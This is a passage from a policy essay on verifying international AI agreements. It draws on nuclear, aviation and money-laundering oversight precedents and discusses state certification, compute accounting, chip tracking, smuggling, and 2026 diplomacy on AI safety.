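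States can also influence who inspects them. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement allowed. Political friendships may also affect how the agency responds to violations. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, whereas it referred Iran in 2006. Iran's violations were much larger and it cooperated less, so favouritism is not the only possible explanation.

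The treaty's biggest exception lets the five states it recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to the IAEA. An AI treaty with the same exception would leave out the United States and China, where inspection would matter most.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators and publishes how well each one complies with its standards. Other countries then decide how to respond to a bad result. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the FAA, the American regulator, can bar a country's airlines if it finds the country's oversight inadequate. The European Union and China have related rules.

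In 2015 ICAO reported a serious safety concern about Thailand, whose regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017. The case is good evidence that losing access to markets can make a government rebuild its regulator, but weaker evidence that flying became safer, because fatal crashes in any one country are too rare to show a change.

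Assessors can also disagree about whether a regulator has improved. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and ICAO declared the problem resolved. The European Union, which had banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, kept its ban for years after ICAO's declaration. The EU may have had stricter standards, or the Kyrgyz regulator may have improved its procedures faster than its practice.

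Audits of regulators can confirm that proper procedures exist and still miss corruption in how they are carried out. In 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had not sat their own licensing exams. The government later cancelled only about 50 licences, so the first figure may have been too high. Pakistan's own inquiry exposed the cheating, not an ICAO audit, which may confirm that a country has a proper exam without finding out who sat it.

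These audits also did not prevent the FAA's mistakes in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators around the world relied on the FAA's certificate because they considered the FAA one of the best aviation regulators.

### Money-laundering reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sends officials from other governments to review each country's defences against money laundering. They examine its laws and rate it on 11 outcomes, such as whether it actually convicts money launderers. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" and the worst go on a "black list". Being on the grey list carries no formal penalty, but it can make foreign banks and investors more cautious.

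In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. That gives governments a strong reason to pass the laws FATF recommends. It is much less clear whether the laws reduce money laundering, because nobody can measure laundering well.

An experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggests that outside pressure matters more than a country's general reputation. They emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, posing as customers seeking untraceable companies. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. This favours the design version of the claim, though the experiment did not randomise which countries came under pressure.

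Powerful countries face less of that pressure. In 2016 FATF's reviewers failed the United States on its rules for identifying the owners of companies, but the country has never been on the grey list. FATF considers all of a country's ratings, and most of the American ones were better. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates spent two years on the grey list and made reforms to get off it.

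### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, run by a new International AI Organization. It would certify states, not developers or models:

1. The organisation would set minimum standards. States might, for example, have to license any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, the companies that carry out such runs, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
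2. Each state would put the standards into law, and its own regulator would check its developers.
3. The organisation would audit the state, including its capacity to enforce the law reliably.
4. Certified states would refuse imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those states.

The threshold is only a hundredth of the one in Illinois's audit law, but Trager and colleagues expected to adjust it as algorithms improved.

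Governments usually hope that someone else will take on the burden of punishing a violator, which weakens enforcement. One option in the plan would address this by requiring a state to apply the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. A minister who made an exception for a friendly country would then put all of the state's AI trade at risk. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could collapse if a few large markets left.

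Trade restrictions would also be easier to apply to chips than to software. A customs officer can at least open a crate of chips, but a company could use an uncertified model to write an accounting program and then sell the program with no trace of the model in it.

National officials would still do the checking, which is a more serious problem in countries with captured regulators. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement to protect secrets. An international inspector with enough access to judge a frontier model might also learn how to build one, and some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear technology. But the United States and China would then inspect their own developers. Either could pass the audit with good laws and hundreds of skilled staff, and then enforce the rules leniently against a national champion.

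Smaller states might get more independent inspection than the leading ones. At a state's request, the organisation would monitor that state's developers directly, but the state would impose any penalties. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to a lift company's. If a sign said that the owner of the house had inspected the lift, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

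A government that wants to protect a developer would not make that request. Certified states could instead make direct monitoring a condition of trade, much as the United States threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges unless American inspectors could examine their auditors. Trager and colleagues mention this option but warn that it would be controversial and might make the organisation's own certificate less valuable.

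### Checking computing use and chip locations

Other researchers have looked for ways to verify an AI agreement even if a state is determined to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking the computing a state declares and finding any it does not declare. Nuclear inspectors faced the same two tasks in North Korea and Iraq.

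They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do. Two use separate devices: taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation.

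Checking declared computing resembles nuclear accounting. Inspectors would estimate how much work a data centre's chips could have done and compare it with the work the state declared. They would also rerun some of that work to check that the state had described it accurately. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. If the estimate is 5% too low, the state could hide about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is five times the licensing threshold Trager and colleagues suggest, but at that rate it would take 19 months to hide a training run large enough for Illinois's audit rule. As with plutonium, accounting is better at catching large violations than small ones.

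Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first locating them, for example by monitoring the factories that make them, and then tracking them. Inspectors could visit or install cameras, or the chips could report their approximate location using a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. States might also try to hide a banned training run by spreading it over many small sites.

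The table ranks these methods by how much they rely on the host state's honesty, from least to most. The order is a judgement and would depend on the details of the agreement.

| Method | What a dishonest host could do | Who else must be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | Hide buildings and disguise their power use | The intelligence agency, which may not show its evidence |
| Chips that report their location or log their work | Extract the keys, or use other chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
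| Sealed sensors and cable taps | Tamper with them or delay repairs | The makers of the devices |
| Foreign inspectors on site | Refuse visas, delay entry, or bribe and threaten inspectors | The inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Coach staff, or punish those who talk | The witnesses |
| Certification of the state | Tell its regulator to go easy on a developer | The organisation's auditors |
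| The state's own records of computing use | Write down false figures | Nobody, because nobody else checks |

Methods near the top still require trust. If chips report their own location, for example, other countries have to trust the company that designed them and the government that could put pressure on it. Both are likely to be American, so China would have good reason to reject this method. Baker and colleagues therefore want rival states to vet the sensors and taps together. The devices would also need tamper-proof enclosures, since Chinese officials have used cotton and sprayed water to cheat automatic air monitors.

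Baker and colleagues consider their plan promising but unfinished. They think states could evade the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology, but they work worst in states that punish people for talking. For now, when a country protects witnesses poorly, other states can rely on little more than inspectors' visits and their own intelligence agencies to check its compliance.

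### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls have already tested how well governments can keep track of AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, although it loosened the rules for some of them in December 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. If all 140,000 had been run together at the speed assumed above, they could have passed Illinois's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks, but smugglers probably sold them to many buyers.

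In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That December, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

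In both cases, brokers lied on forms, and few officials had the time or knowledge to check what was in the boxes. As far as the public charges show, neither case depended on a bribed customs officer. Singapore is one of the least corrupt countries by the usual measures, so official honesty was not enough to keep the trade out. Honesty probably did help afterwards, when Singapore investigated a profitable business in its own territory.

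Corruption would make the problem worse because smugglers can choose their route. Suppose they could send chips through any of 20 countries, and each has a 10% chance of having a customs office that takes bribes. The chance that at least one does is 88%. Export controls therefore depend less on the average honesty of these countries than on the honesty of the worst one. Chips with built-in location reporting would help because exporters could check where they had ended up without asking a customs officer.

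### Whether weak states matter

Some people in the debate about international oversight think corruption in most countries hardly matters for frontier AI. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that the companies building frontier models, making chips and running data centres are overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. A treaty could then cover most frontier training with honest inspection in those two countries, and weak regulators elsewhere would have little to regulate.

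The main objection is that developers could move. This has happened on a large scale in shipping, where Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, though few of the owners live there. AI rules differ enough to make moving attractive. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions cover similar subjects but diverge in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical trigger.

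A shipowner can change a ship's registration with some paperwork, but a frontier data centre is harder to move because it needs a huge power supply and chips that the exporting country can withhold. Differences in rules between countries may give developers a reason to relocate, but so far they are weaker evidence that any have done so. A developer might find it easier to stay where it is and release a risky model through a subsidiary abroad. Ports can partly remedy lenient ship registration by detaining ships from states that fail to meet international standards, and large markets could treat AI services in the same way.

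Data centres abroad are a more immediate concern, because companies are already building them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, will host a very large AI campus with American chips. A host government would control the guards, the power supply and any inspectors' visas, and could use that control to copy a model's files or hide how someone was using the chips. The United States could make access for inspectors a condition of exporting the chips, but this would protect other countries only if American officials enforced it against a valuable partner.

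Oversight of downloadable models matters most before release, in the developer's home state. Trager and colleagues point out that running an advanced model takes far less computing than creating one, so many more people can do it. That can make every state's oversight seem important, but no inspectorate can recall a model once its files are public.

Corruption and capture matter most in the leading states. If two countries host nearly all frontier training, the failure of one inspectorate could leave about half of the world's most capable models without a reliable check. Weak states matter mainly as transit routes for chips and hosts for data centres, and the leading states have some power to set conditions on both.

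### Where diplomacy stands

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to outside inspection. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, but Chatham House says that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model files and training processes. An agreement that met both governments' objections would allow very little inspection.

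The United States and China have agreed on smaller steps. After a summit in Washington that September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. A government that receives a warning through the incident channel still has to take it on trust.

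On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Those authorities oversee the commitments, with independent third-party evaluation, which developers promise to support "where appropriate". As with certification of states, each country's own officials have the main responsibility, but no international body audits them.

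The list of signatories has grown from six states in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) to nine in the Dutch version, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch one also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI and Anthropic signed but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

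At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and compared AI with aviation and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Similar oversight for AI is a reasonable aim, but Chatham House points out that the UN generally cannot override powerful governments on technology, and thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

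Participants in Barbados also asked for stronger institutions in the Global South and for regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. These pools would need safeguards, because the officials running them could sell access or reserve it for friends. The pools would also give smaller states practice in recording who uses advanced chips and for what, which any verification scheme would require.

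### Corruption scores as an entry test

A treaty could deny recognition to AI certificates from countries with poor corruption scores. There is a precedent in American foreign aid, where the Millennium Challenge Corporation normally requires a country to score above the median for its income group on Control of Corruption to receive a large grant.

An AI treaty needs the countries that have frontier developers, so it cannot turn countries away as freely as aid donors can. A minimum score of 50 on the Corruption Perceptions Index would exclude China, and with it a large share of the world's frontier training. A minimum low enough to include China would exclude few states with much AI to inspect. The United States would meet either minimum, although the index largely omits lobbying and other lawful influence.

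Countries just below a minimum score could be excluded because of measurement error. If the minimum were 40, there would be about a one-in-four chance that India, which scored 39, really belonged above it. A minimum would also be unfair to honest regulators in corrupt states. It would exclude poorer countries most often, although many of them are asking for help to build the institutions they would need to qualify.

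Treaty conditions based on a country's conduct would be easier to defend than conditions based on its corruption score. A treaty could require every member, whatever its score, to admit inspectors it did not choose, let them repeat a random sample of its tests, and accept a penalty for refusing either. Scores could still help decide how often to inspect a new member, but after a year or two the inspectors' own findings would be a better guide.
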